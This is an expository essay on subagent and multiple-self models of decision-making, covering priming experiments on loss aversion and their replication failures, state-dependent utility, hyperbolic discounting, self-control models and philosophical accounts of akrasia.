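The situation determines which subself is in control. Footsteps outside at night activate the self-protection subself, and an attractive stranger activates the mate-acquisition subself. Hachette Book Group, which publishes Kenrick and Griskevicius's popular book *The Rational Animal*, says each subself steers a person when it "takes its turn at the controls". As stated, the rule doesn't specify which subself takes control when both cues occur at once.

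In *Kenrick and Griskevicius’s The Rational Animal*, Collins describes one of the book's experiments. People watched a clip from either the horror film *The Shining* or the romance *Before Sunrise*, then saw commercials that presented products as either popular ("visited by over a million people a year") or unusual ("limited edition"). Those who saw the horror film preferred the popular products, while those who saw the romance preferred the unusual ones. Kenrick and Griskevicius argue that a frightened person looks for safety in numbers, while a person who wants a partner tries to stand out.

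### Deep rationality

A viewer who likes popular products after a frightening film and unusual products after a romantic one looks inconsistent. In *Deep Rationality*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2009) propose a different standard, by which a choice is deeply rational if it comes from a tendency that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. This means judging the frightened viewer's choice by how well such choices kept people safe, and the choice of the viewer in a romantic mood by how well such choices attracted partners.

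Brase (2014), in *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep*, concludes that no single standard of rationality can cover all human thinking. Good food and good partners are judged by different criteria, so the mind needs separate mechanisms with separate standards. Brase expects people to break general rules such as transitivity when they face problems that none of these mechanisms evolved to solve.

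The conclusion doesn't follow from the difference between food and partners, because expected utility theory only requires that a person's preferences be consistent. One utility function can rank meals by taste and partners by kindness. Difficulties start when two goals compete for the same money or evening. Brase's own example is deciding whether to have a child, where several motives can conflict. The person then needs an exchange rate between the motives, just as the delivery robot needed one between parcels and battery charge.

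Brase also tells a story about a village idiot who always takes the nickel when people offer him a nickel or a dime. They laugh at him, but he knows the offers would stop if he took the dime. After three offers he has 15 cents instead of 10. Brase uses the story to show that a choice can look foolish over a short period and sensible over a longer one, and deep rationality uses the very long period over which natural selection shaped the mind. But explaining the man's choice doesn't require a new standard of rationality, because he is maximizing his money in the ordinary way, with future offers counted.

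Deep rationality also differs from ordinary rationality in that it concerns how many descendants a tendency produced on average in the past, which may have little to do with what is good for the person who has the tendency now. Kenrick and Griskevicius accept that these tendencies can backfire in modern surroundings. The arbiter has to be well adapted too, because a subself that is good at attracting partners is no help if it takes control during a meeting with the bank. If every subself tended to increase the number of descendants, and the arbiter always gave control to the one that would increase it most, a person would resemble the learning agent whose options all served one reward.

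### Three experiments on loss aversion

The most direct test of the theory concerns loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. By a common estimate, losing $100 affects people about twice as strongly as gaining $100. (An expected-utility maximizer can also mind losses more than gains, if each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. For small sums, however, that difference should be tiny.)

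Li, Kenrick and colleagues, in *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations* (2012), predicted that loss aversion would depend on which motive was active. Fear should increase it in both sexes, because caution about losses suits someone in danger. They argued that women are choosier about partners because they have to invest more in each child, so ancestral men had to take risks to stand out. A romantic motive should therefore make men less loss averse and have little effect on women.

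The experimenters tried to arouse these motives by priming, exposing people to words, pictures or stories that activate an idea or motive without telling them the purpose. In the first experiment, they told students that the study was a test of memory for text. Each student read a story of about 800 words. In the romantic story, the reader meets a desirable person, spends the day with them and ends it with a passionate kiss. In the control story, the reader looks for a lost household item and is delighted to find it.

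The students then answered questions about money, supposedly to give their memory of the story time to fade. They imagined they ranked exactly in the middle of their peers on seven things, such as respect, safety from disease and the ability to get dates. For each one, they stated how much they would pay, up to $1,000, to move up by 10 or 30 percentile points, and how much they would pay to avoid moving down by the same amount. Someone who would pay more to avoid the fall than to get the rise is loss averse.

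The second experiment used a different measure and a control story about tidying a desk. Half the students rated, on a scale from −5 to +5, how happy or unhappy they would be to gain $50, $500, $5,000 or $50,000. The other half did the same for losses. All of them also rated gains or losses in their financial rank. The third experiment used smaller sums, from $50 to $400, and added a frightening story. In it, the reader is alone in a house at night, hears noises, calls out and gets no answer. The story ends as an intruder is about to enter the bedroom.

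The numbers in brackets are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's scores that the story explains after setting aside the other factors.

| Experiment | Students | Men after the romantic story | Women after the romantic story | Both sexes after the intruder story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 (73 women) | Less loss averse (0.04) | No significant change | Not tested |
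| 2 | 113 (53 women) | Less loss averse (0.08) | No significant change | Not tested |
| 3 | 211 (134 women) | Less loss averse (0.03) | No significant change | More loss averse (0.04) |

In the first and third experiments, the men who had read the romantic story even gave gains more weight than losses. The intruder story helps rule out the explanation that any exciting story makes men careless about losses.

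The results match the predictions closely, but the groups were small. The 77 men in the third experiment were divided among three stories and two kinds of question, so each group had about 13. All the money was imaginary, although Li and colleagues point out that earlier research on loss aversion got similar results with real money. More important for a theory about which subself is in control, the second and third experiments measured how students expected to feel, not what they decided.

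### Eight attempts to repeat the findings

In 2015 the psychologist David Shanks and colleagues published a review of 43 results from 15 articles on romantic priming, and eight new studies. Shanks and Vadillo (2019) defend that work against its critics in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*.

The review found that smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that some results are missing or distorted. Small studies give noisy estimates, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. The pattern the review found arises if journals publish small studies only when they find something, or if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that shows an effect, a practice known as p-hacking.

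The eight new studies had more than 1,600 participants, and none reproduced the effects. Two of them repeated earlier experiments on risky sex and gambling, with samples about three times as large. The original effects were around 0.8 standard deviations, and the new estimates were zero. Another study, with 650 people, repeated the loss-aversion experiment. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plan before they collected data. They compared 222 people who received the romantic prime with 222 who didn't, and found no difference between the groups for men or women of any age. The participants as a whole were loss averse, so the measure could detect loss aversion.

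Sundie, Beal, Neuberg and Kenrick replied in 2018. (Neuberg and Kenrick had also worked on the 2012 experiments.) They argued, among other things, that romantic priming depends on context and that Shanks's team had tested the wrong people, including some as old as 60 and some who weren't heterosexual. Shanks and Vadillo answered that in the two gambling and sex studies only 12 of 235 participants were homosexual and fewer than a tenth were over 35, and that leaving out either group didn't change the results. They also cited large projects that had repeated similar priming experiments in many places. In one, the effect of priming people with money hardly varied among 36 laboratories in countries as different as Malaysia, Brazil and the United States.

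Sundie and colleagues also objected that the review covered only the effects that the original researchers had predicted. When they included all 144 available results, the suspicious pattern almost disappeared. But many of the added results came from tests that nobody had expected to show an effect. One study had tested whether sexual pictures change how people judge the length of a line, to check that they don't. Researchers have little reason to hide failing to find an effect on a check like that, so adding such results dilutes the evidence of bias. Shanks and Vadillo demonstrated this with simulated studies in which priming had no effect. When they mixed 100 unselected results with about 25 selected for being significant, a standard test detected the bias only 32 percent of the time.

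Shanks and Vadillo have the better argument on this point, but their own analysis still found a small effect. When they corrected all 144 results for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.24 to 0.12 standard deviations, which was distinguishable from zero. An experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, so one with 222 in each group can't rule it out. But the effect on men in the first of the 2012 experiments was about 0.5, and a shift of only 0.12 is hard to describe as a different self taking control.

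Sundie and colleagues also used a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values in a set of studies are distributed. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually count values below 0.05 as significant. Real effects produce many values far below 0.05, while p-hacking tends to produce values just under it. They concluded from the p-curve that the effects were real. But the same analysis estimated that an average study in this literature had only a 37 percent chance of detecting its effect. Three studies with that chance would all succeed about one time in twenty, yet almost every published study had succeeded. When Shanks and Vadillo removed some tests that they considered unsuitable for a p-curve, the estimate fell to 22 percent. Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016), an earlier independent examination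 of the same literature, also found irregularities, according to Shanks and Vadillo.

Finally, the new studies' romantic prime may have been too weak, although Shanks's team found that it increased people's desire for a romantic partner by 0.41 standard deviations. The motive became at least somewhat stronger, but people's choices stayed the same.

### Later tests of romantic cues

Shanks and Vadillo called for new preregistered studies and noted that one, on self-control, generosity and honesty, had already succeeded in 2017. *He Loves the One He Has Invested In* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extensive set of studies on the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already spent money or effort on it. *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women* (Dolan, 2025) describes seven experiments, six of them preregistered, and a field study.

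In one experiment, 231 people either rated photographs of attractive people and imagined a date, or rated photographs of apartments and imagined a talk with a landlord. They then decided whether to keep funding an aircraft project after a competitor had produced something better, and whether to use a $100 concert ticket or a $50 ticket to a concert they would enjoy more. The romantic task made men more likely to stick with the larger investment and had no effect on women. In another experiment, with 561 people, it made men more likely to keep a restaurant reservation if they had paid a deposit, but not if the reservation was free.

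For the field study, the researchers sold discount cards for a campus coffee shop to 240 students. Men whose cards had a romantic design used them more often than men with plain cards. Real purchases are better evidence than choices about imaginary money, but the men may simply have liked the romantic cards better. Giving some students free cards would have helped separate the two explanations.

This is the best evidence so far that romantic cues affect men's decisions, but it appears to conflict with the 2012 experiments. Li and colleagues note that researchers often use loss aversion to explain the sunk-cost bias. If romance erases loss aversion in men, it should also weaken their sunk-cost bias, but Chen's team found that it strengthened the bias. They attribute the effect to a mindset focused on carrying out plans, so both findings could be true. Still, evolutionary reasoning about courtship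 led one team to predict that men would care less about losses and another to predict that men would give more weight to what they had already spent.

*New psychology research finds romantic cues reduce self-control and increase risky behavior* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments by the psychologist Heng Li. In one, 74 percent of people who had seen romantic advertisements chose a ticket for bungee jumping over one for a garden exhibition, compared with 53 percent of people who had seen advertisements for gadgets. In another, students who read a romantic story in a dormitory preferred the bungee jump, but those who read it in a library didn't. Li proposes that romance weakens self-control, an explanation that doesn't require a subself with its own goals. The library experiment had only 90 students in four groups, and Dolan mentions no preregistration.

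Reviews of priming in general haven't settled the matter either. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined many experiments with different kinds of primes and found a moderate average effect. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that an average is not very informative when results vary this much. The effect in a new study could fall anywhere in a very wide range, including below zero, so a prime might well shift behavior in the opposite direction from the one intended.

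### Priming, motives and modules

Researchers disagree about whether brief cues such as stories and photographs change unrelated decisions. The evidence is now mostly against an effect on loss aversion, while the evidence for an effect on sunk-cost decisions is promising but recent.

Motives almost certainly change choices, even if priming experiments fail to show it. Hungry people choose food, and people who hear an intruder stop caring about the television. A student in a laboratory who reads about an intruder knows there isn't one, so we learn little about real fear when priming fails. Collins, who criticizes the book's reliance on priming, still believes that men take more risks in the presence of attractive women. Alempaki reports experiments with more than 1,900 people in which priming had no systematic effect on how much risk they accepted, but people who felt better took more risk.

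The claim that the mind consists of separate modules, each with its own rules, goes a step further. Li and colleagues point to birds, which learn their song early in life, learn to avoid a poisonous food after one trial, and update their memory of food stores every day, using memory systems in different parts of the brain. That is good evidence for specialized learning, but it doesn't show that a different decision-maker takes charge when a man is looking for a partner. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* treats the seven motives as systems that direct perception, feeling and behavior. A questionnaire can measure how much people care about each motive, but not whether the motives take turns in control.

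Brase allows modules to exchange information, much as the lungs and the circulation depend on each other, and to have blurred boundaries. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because a single program that takes hunger or fear as an input can produce the same behavior, as with the chess program. It would be better evidence if one motive could go wrong without disturbing the others, as in the modular version of the simulated animal.

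A mind can be modular without being deeply rational. *From Is to Ought* contrasts Brase's account with that of Goel, who thinks a late-evolved rational system often fails to suppress older, instinctive responses. On Goel's account, a man who becomes reckless around an attractive woman is showing a failure of control, not the good judgment of another self.

### When one utility function is enough

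Suppose a person takes a meal over a book when hungry and a book over a meal otherwise. If the only outcomes are "meal" and "book", no single utility function fits, because the preference reverses. But eating while hungry is a different experience from eating on a full stomach. Counting the person's state as part of the outcome gives a single function, for example:

| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
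| Meal | 10 | 2 |
| Book | 4 | 4 |

Economists call this state-dependent utility. Expected utility works as before, except that the utility of an option x now depends on the state s:

EU(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability of that state. The person may well have a hungry subself and a reading subself that take turns, but their choices between meals and books are those of one expected-utility maximizer.

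We can also use the table to predict new choices. If the person has to order in the morning for that evening, and the chance of being hungry by then is p, the meal is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. The book is worth 4. The person should therefore order the meal if the chance of hunger is above one in four, and the book if it is below. Someone who orders the meal whenever they are hungry in the morning, even if morning hunger doesn't predict evening hunger, is not maximizing this function.

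Danger can work in the same way, since company is worth more to someone a stranger is following. It can also change the probabilities. Footsteps outside are evidence of a burglar, so an expected-utility maximizer who hears them should lock the door even though their preferences haven't changed.

Neither explanation covers a man whose attitude to losses changes because he has watched a film. Suppose he normally gives losses twice the weight of gains, but gives them equal weight just after watching a romantic film. A dealer offers him a bet, to be settled next month, with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. After the film, the bet is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25 to him, so he pays $10 for it. The next day losses count double again, and the bet is worth 75 − 100 = −25. Paying the dealer $10 to take it back counts as −20, which is better than −25, so he pays. He has lost $20 and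 no longer has the bet, and the dealer can repeat both trades after the next romantic film.

Unlike the agent with the twenty coins, whose sub-programs each got something for their money, the man gets nothing, because he never keeps the bet until it is settled. If he foresaw on the first evening that he would pay to get rid of the bet, he would not buy it.

One could still write down a utility function for him by treating "winning $150 after buying the bet in a romantic mood" as a separate outcome. But the film doesn't change what $150 will buy next month or who will be there to enjoy it, so by Gustafsson's rule it doesn't count as a difference between outcomes. A new relationship would count, because if he had met someone and expected to spend the winnings on dates, the money might be worth more to him.

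The rule does not fully settle what it is rational to care about, so a theorist who uses state-dependent utility should accept practical limits. They should specify the relevant states before seeing the choices, measure those states independently (hunger by the hours since the last meal, for instance), and keep the same numbers when predicting new choices. Without these limits, they can explain away any inconsistency by adding another state, just as they could by defining utility over entire histories.

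Deep rationality can become untestable in the same way, because one of the seven goals will fit almost any choice after the fact. In all three of the 2012 experiments, women became slightly more loss averse after the romantic story, but the change was never statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that this caution may be adaptive, because mistakes about partners used to harm women more than men. They also suggest that women might become less loss averse if men were scarce or a child's safety were at stake. Researchers can test these ideas if they commit to them beforehand. The original prediction about men named the motive, the sex and the direction of the change in advance, so the experiment with 650 people could count against it.

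## A person's successive selves and the problem of self-control

A frightening film or footsteps in the night can change which motive is in control. But preferences can also change just because time passes, as when someone who planned to go running switches off the alarm at six. Economists and psychologists often describe such a person as a series of selves, one for each day or moment. Each self is a subagent with preferences about the person's whole future, but it has control only during its own moment. Time determines whose turn it is, so the selves can't compete for control and can only try to influence what later selves do.

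### How a small reward overtakes a larger one

People discount delayed rewards, as the learning agents did. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people do so hyperbolically:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first day of delay, but only about 8 percent of its remaining value between the tenth day and the eleventh.

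Suppose someone can have either 50 on a certain day or 100 three days after that.

| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.55 | 7.14 | The 100 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 16.67 | Neither |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | The 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | The 50 |

When both rewards are far off, the person intends to wait for the 100. Two days before the 50 is due, the person switches to preferring the 50, despite having learned nothing new and using the same formula throughout.

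A constant discount rate never produces a switch in preference. If every day of delay takes 10 percent off a reward's value, the 100 is always worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 times as much as the 50, however far away they both are. Someone who discounts by 30 percent a day is very impatient but still consistent, since they value the 100 at only 0.69 times the 50 and prefer the 50 from any distance.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if discounting depends only on how far away a date is, a constant rate is the only kind that keeps plans stable. Someone who spreads their savings over several years in the best way makes the last dollar equally valuable in each year, after discounting. The plan remains the best one only if the years keep the same weights relative to each other as they come closer. In 1957, the person must compare 1957 with 1958 exactly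 as they did in 1956, and this requires a constant rate. (Caring more about a particular date, such as a birthday, does no harm, because it matters just as much from every distance.)

People's choices do switch in this way. *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2011) cites an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82 percent of people chose about $175 now over $192 in four weeks. When the experimenters added 26 weeks to both dates, only 37 percent chose the smaller amount. With a constant discount rate, the extra weeks would have made no difference.

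A dealer could exploit someone who discounts hyperbolically. Ten days before the 50 is due, the person would pay up to 2.59 to swap it for the 100. One day before it is due, they would pay up to 5 to swap back. If the dealer charges 2 for the first swap and 4 for the second, the person ends up with the original 50, less 6. This isn't a money pump in the strict sense, because the person's preferences change between the two trades.

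### Naive, sophisticated and committed choosers

Strotz distinguishes three ways people plan when a later self will want something else. A naive chooser, whom he calls a spendthrift, makes the plan that seems best now and assumes later selves will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts which plans later selves will abandon and picks the best of the rest. A committed chooser removes the option a later self would prefer or attaches a penalty to it.

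Suppose a person has to pay 5, ten days in advance, to be offered the choice between the 50 and the 100. For another 1, they can rule out the 50.

| Chooser | Pays now | Receives later | Net value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 50 | −0.45 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Committed | 6 | 100 | 1.14 |

The naive chooser pays 5 because they expect to receive the 100, but then takes the 50. On the day of the payment, the 100 is worth 7.14 to them and the 50 only 4.55. The sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and declines to pay. Ten days later, however, the committed chooser would rather have the 50 and would regard the commitment as a loss of 25.

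Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he would have earned by being paid sooner. He thinks uncertainty about the future keeps commitment from being more common, because people also make sacrifices to keep their options open.

An expected-utility maximizer with stable preferences has no reason to remove one of its own options, except to influence somebody else, because it could simply not choose that option. But people often do this. Schelling (1980) mentions people who put their alarm clocks on the far side of the bedroom, and a company dining room that took lunch orders at 9:30 a.m., when people were least tempted. More drastically, some people have their jaws wired shut.

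Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes problems of self-control from ordinary changes of mood. Two hotel guests may both know that they will want to watch the late movie, but one makes sure the room has a television and the other asks for a room without one. The first guest has something like a referee, who treats each passing mood fairly. The second has only selves that take turns and try to restrict one another. Schelling compares this second person to a small group of people playing a strategic game, and doesn't expect the person's choices to be transitive. Because these selves are never active at the same time, they can hardly negotiate the kind of contracts that simultaneously active subagents can make.

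The law doesn't help much either. A guest at a weight-loss camp can't legally bind the managers to refuse a later request to leave, because nobody can make an enforceable contract with themselves.

It is also unclear which self deserves help. Schelling describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop, but the burning saves his life. Schelling first thought the case was easy because Ahab would be grateful afterward. He later doubted that this gratitude proves much, since the self who is grateful no longer feels the pain. He tentatively concluded that even in his own case he could not weigh the pain against the life, just as he could not if they belonged to two different people. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that he is biased because he writes only when he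 is awake, and so leaves out the view of the self who would rather stay in bed.

Strotz also compares a person over time to a multitude of individuals, but suggests a practical rule that we can trust people to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of those dates is close. This rule works for the choice between the 50 and the 100, where every self more than two days away agrees. It would be less fair to Ahab, because everyone finds it easy to be brave from a distance.

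### Personal rules as bargains

People also resist temptation without locks or contracts. Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain among successive selves, which a person makes by adopting a rule such as "no drinking on weekdays". The rule works by making each choice stand for a whole series of similar choices.

Suppose the choice between 50 now and 100 in three days comes up every day for 30 days. Adding up the discounted rewards gives today's self the following totals:

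| Today | The other 29 days | Total value today |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 50 | Wait for the 100 | 251 |
| Wait for the 100 | Wait for the 100 | 226 |
| Take the 50 | Take the 50 | 200 |
| Wait for the 100 | Take the 50 | 175 |

Today's self would most like to take the 50 and have every later self wait. But it prefers always waiting to always taking, because in most of the choices both rewards are still far off. If today's choice settled all the later ones, today's self would wait. With these numbers, this requires a series of at least 15 choices. If the discount rate were constant, grouping the choices would change nothing, since every pair of rewards would have the same ranking.

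Today's choice can influence later ones through the person's expectations. Someone who drinks tonight despite the rule learns that they will probably drink tomorrow too, which gives tomorrow's self less reason to hold out. Each self keeps the rule to preserve the expectation that later selves will too, so no arbiter has to enforce the bargain. X and Y had no arbiter either when they wasted their coins, but they knew there were only ten turns, while a person trying to stay sober usually faces no known last day.

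Ainslie's *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* argues that an intention can prevail over a long period only if it is stable, and that stability requires properties of rational choice such as transitivity and indifference to context. So a self that has no interest in decision theory for its own sake may still have a reason to act consistently.

But the bargain can fail if a person convinces themselves that tonight is an exception, perhaps because it is a birthday. They can then take the 50 and still expect to wait on other days. A rule with a clear boundary, such as never drinking at all, makes such exceptions harder to justify. A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the problem as getting through the period when the drink is preferable. Someone like the writer John Cheever might plan a productive evening each morning, then ruin it by drinking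 in the afternoon.

The theory also does not predict a single outcome. The same person with the same rewards may always drink or always abstain, depending on what they expect of themselves. This fits the way a single lapse can end years of sobriety, but it makes the theory hard to test.

### A patient self that pays for restraint

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, avoid this uncertainty by assuming one patient self and a series of impulsive ones. All of them get the same enjoyment from the present, but only the patient self cares about the future. In each period:

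1. The patient self chooses how much restraint to use. Restraint changes what the impulsive self wants, at some cost to them both.
2. The impulsive self does whatever it now likes best, and a new impulsive self replaces it in the next period.

An impulsive self never looks ahead, so the patient self can predict exactly how it will respond. There is then a lowest price at which the patient self can bring about each action, and the game between the selves turns into a single problem:

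maximize Σ δ^(t−1) · [ u(a_t) − C(a_t) ].

Here u(a_t) is the enjoyment from the action a_t taken in period t, δ is a constant discount factor, and C(a_t) is the cost of the least restraint that produces the action. Chance and the effects of actions on later periods enter in the usual way. Fudenberg and Levine proved that the game's equilibria are the same as the solutions to this problem. The main conditions are that restraint always has a cost and that enough of it can produce any action.

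In the simplest version, self-control reduces the value of a choice in proportion to the enjoyment the impulsive self gives up. Suppose cake is worth 10 now and nothing later, while fruit is worth 6 now and 5 later. Fruit is better in total, 11 to 10, but choosing it means giving up 4 now. If restraint subtracts 0.5 for each unit given up, fruit is worth only 11 − 2 = 9, and the person eats the cake. If it subtracts 0.1, fruit is worth 10.6, and the person eats the fruit.

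The patient self would also pay to keep cake out of the house. In the model, people limit their spending in a similar way, by deciding at the bank, where there is nothing to buy, how much cash to take to a nightclub. They need no restraint at the nightclub because they have only as much as they planned to spend. But if they unexpectedly win a small amount there, they spend all of it. This explains why people can be very cautious about small bets. Suppose someone with $300,000 in wealth and $300 in cash is offered an even chance to win $105 or lose $100. The loss would take a third of the evening's money, so they decline. They would still accept a good bet for thousands of dollars, because they would save most of the winnings.

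Fudenberg and Levine say their model may equally well describe one self with two interacting subsystems. The basic version's predictions depend too much on timing. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that just adding periods in which nobody acts could change them. The problem goes away if the short-run self cares a little about the future.

### When the cost of restraint breaks expected utility

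When the cost of restraint is proportional, the patient self obeys expected utility theory in choosing among gambles. If there is a one-in-four chance of getting the chosen dessert, the values of the cake and the fruit and the cost of restraint all shrink to a quarter. The patient self still chooses cake, which is worth 2.5, over fruit, which is worth 2.25 after subtracting the cost of restraint.

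Now suppose that restraint gets harder the more of it a person uses, so that it lowers the value of an option by the square of the enjoyment given up, divided by 8. Restraint still lowers the value of choosing fruit for certain by 4²/8 = 2, so the person prefers cake, at 10, to fruit, at 9. With a one-in-four chance of dessert, the person gives up only 1 unit of enjoyment on average, which lowers the value of fruit by 1/8. Fruit is now worth 2.75 − 0.125 = 2.625, more than cake at 2.5. Mixing the same chance of getting nothing into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

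Adding an option that the person never chooses can also change their choice. The following numbers simplify an example that Fudenberg and Levine discuss, using the same squared cost:

| Dessert | Enjoyment now | Total before restraint | Broccoli and yogurt offered | All three offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Frozen yogurt | 4 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Ice cream | 8 | 5 | Not offered | 5 |

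The person chooses broccoli over yogurt, but switches to yogurt as a compromise when there is also ice cream to resist.

Some evidence suggests that restraint becomes disproportionately harder as the demands on self-control increase. In one experiment, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorize a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were in front of them, 63 percent of those with a seven-digit number chose the cake, compared with 41 percent of those with a two-digit number. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. This fits the idea that memorizing and restraint draw on a common resource, although Fudenberg and Levine concede that the result could also be explained if the difficulty rose only in proportion to the demands. The broader theory that self-control runs down with use has held up poorly since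 then. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on it and found almost no effect.

Gambles provide a more direct test. Fudenberg and Levine cite a study in which 58 percent of people preferred a sure €9 to an 80 percent chance of €12. When the choice was between a 10 percent chance of €9 and an 8 percent chance of €12, only 22 percent preferred the €9. An expected-utility maximizer would choose the €9 both times or neither time. In the model, the sure €9 tempts the cautious impulsive self, but a small chance of €9 doesn't tempt it much. The same idea predicts that uncertainty makes people more patient. In Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, the share who took the immediate $175 fell from 82 to 39 percent when both payments had only an even chance of arriving. A later study didn't find this effect, but its sample was very small.

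When self-control becomes increasingly difficult, a person's choices can violate expected utility theory if the outcomes are only desserts and money. But restraint is unpleasant, and it seems rational to care about that. If "fruit after a hard struggle" and "fruit after an easy one" count as different outcomes, the patient self maximizes expected utility again. As with hunger, this distinction is justified only if researchers can measure the struggle separately from the choice.

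### Does irrationality require a divided mind?

The person who takes the 50 thinks at that moment that the 50 is better. The philosopher Donald Davidson was concerned with a different case, in which people do one thing while thinking that another would be better. In his example, a man throws a fallen branch into a hedge in a park, and on the way home worries that it might hurt someone there. He decides that going back isn't worth the trouble, all things considered, and goes back anyway.

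The man has a reason to go back, since the branch may be dangerous. But he also believes that he should do what he judges best overall, and his wish to move the branch makes him ignore that principle without being a reason to ignore it. Davidson noticed that mental causes that aren't reasons for their effects are common between people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish to have you there causes your wish to come in, but isn't a reason for it. He concluded that irrationality within one person also requires a boundary between cause and effect. The parts of the mind it separates are groups of beliefs and desires that make sense together, and they needn't be complete selves.

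The argument resembles one that Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, attributes to Plato, that the soul must have parts because people want and reject the same thing at once. Roelofs thinks such arguments depend on what a self is. If a self is something that mental life produces, such as a personality or a stream of memories, one person could have several, but if it is whatever makes mental life possible, inner conflict is much less reason to think there is more than one.

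Alfred Mele and other philosophers reply to Davidson that a desire can be stronger than the person who has it thinks it should be. That seems enough to explain the man in the park. Drawing a boundary in the mind wherever a cause fails to be a reason only labels the failure, much as dividing the chess program on paper explained none of its moves. A boundary would explain more if it also let us predict which other beliefs and desires the man would ignore.

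Brian Hedden defends the time-slice view, which holds that rationality applies only at a moment. He thinks even a person whose preferences keep changing may be fully rational. One argument for the view is that we shouldn't have to solve puzzles about personal identity, such as which of two perfect copies would be you, before we can say what you should do. Another is that a past preference can't guide someone who no longer has it and may have forgotten it. Hedden therefore compares successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whose joint loss doesn't prove that either was irrational.

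The usual reply is that people are planners. Michael Bratman argues that an intention is more than a strong desire, because someone who intends to do something treats the question as settled and resists reopening it. Someone who has booked a flight to Rome can stop comparing cities and start looking for hotels, and friends can arrange to meet them there. The person loses these benefits if they reconsider whenever Rome looks slightly less attractive. Hedden can answer that a past plan matters only because the person has reasons now to stick to it, such as the price of the ticket.

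Hedden's comparison fits the 30 daily choices exactly, because the values in that table form a Prisoner's Dilemma. But today's self may have more in common with the other players than a prisoner does, since it cares about all the later rewards and will soon become one of the selves it is playing against. Every self with at least 15 choices left prefers always waiting to always taking. It seems reasonable to call a person irrational for missing a plan that all of these selves prefer, if they could have adopted it. The case for calling the person irrational is much weaker when the selves share no such plan, as with Ahab under the iron.

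### Why people are as consistent as they are

If people consist of conflicting subagents, it is surprising that most people manage their lives fairly well. Kaj Sotala tries to explain this in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. (Akrasia means acting against one's better judgment.) Sotala calls people coherent if they switch to a better way of achieving their goals when they become aware of one. People are often coherent by this standard. For example, someone who learns that doing their chores in a different order would save time usually changes the order.

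In Sotala's model, subagents send bids for and against actions to the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions. A strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins. Suppose someone habitually looks at their phone when bored. The habit bids for looking at the phone, and a subagent that plans ahead bids for letting the mind wander. Imagining the benefits of letting the mind wander can lead more subagents to bid for it. If it turns out to be more rewarding than looking at the phone, the bids for it gain weight over time.

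Some bids count for more because they concern more important things, such as survival. Sotala thinks the brain thereby implicitly calculates expected utility, with weights that evolution and culture have set. The heaviest bids come from "protectors", subagents that try to keep something painful from happening again. For example, a boy named Eric learns at home that disagreeing is dangerous, so he develops a protector that makes him say yes to everything. This leads him to take on too much as an adult, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for favors. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse.

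In this account, people therefore fail to change when some of their subagents aren't convinced that the change is an improvement. Unhealthy food, for example, has tasted good every time, but the person has only read about its risks. Distant rewards may also never arrive. This risk can't by itself explain the switch between the 50 and the 100, because a constant daily risk of losing a reward has the same effect as a constant discount rate.

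The best evidence Sotala cites supports a distinction between habits and deliberate, goal-directed control. Rats under chronic stress keep responding in the same way even when the outcome has lost its value. This is evidence for at least two modes of control, but not for the whole population of protectors described in Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. The claim that weighted bids amount to an expected utility calculation is also weak, because it holds only if the weights stay consistent from one choice to the next, and Sotala offers no measurements of them.

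The model can also explain too much. If someone keeps a bad habit, we can always suppose that a hidden protector objects to giving it up, and then nothing the person does would count as incoherent. In the comments, Sotala describes the posts as a preliminary version of an intuitive model, written down before a wider search of the literature. One reader suggested testing the model on people with dissociative identity disorder, in whom separate personalities seem to take control and communicate poorly with each other.

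## A committee in which every member has a veto

In Sotala's account, people keep bad habits because some of their subagents oppose changing them. A stricter arrangement gives every subagent a veto, as in the delivery robot that changed its plan only if no subagent objected. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that such an agent can be sensible even though no utility function describes it. He withdrew the claim four years later, and other researchers have since defended a version of it.

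### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

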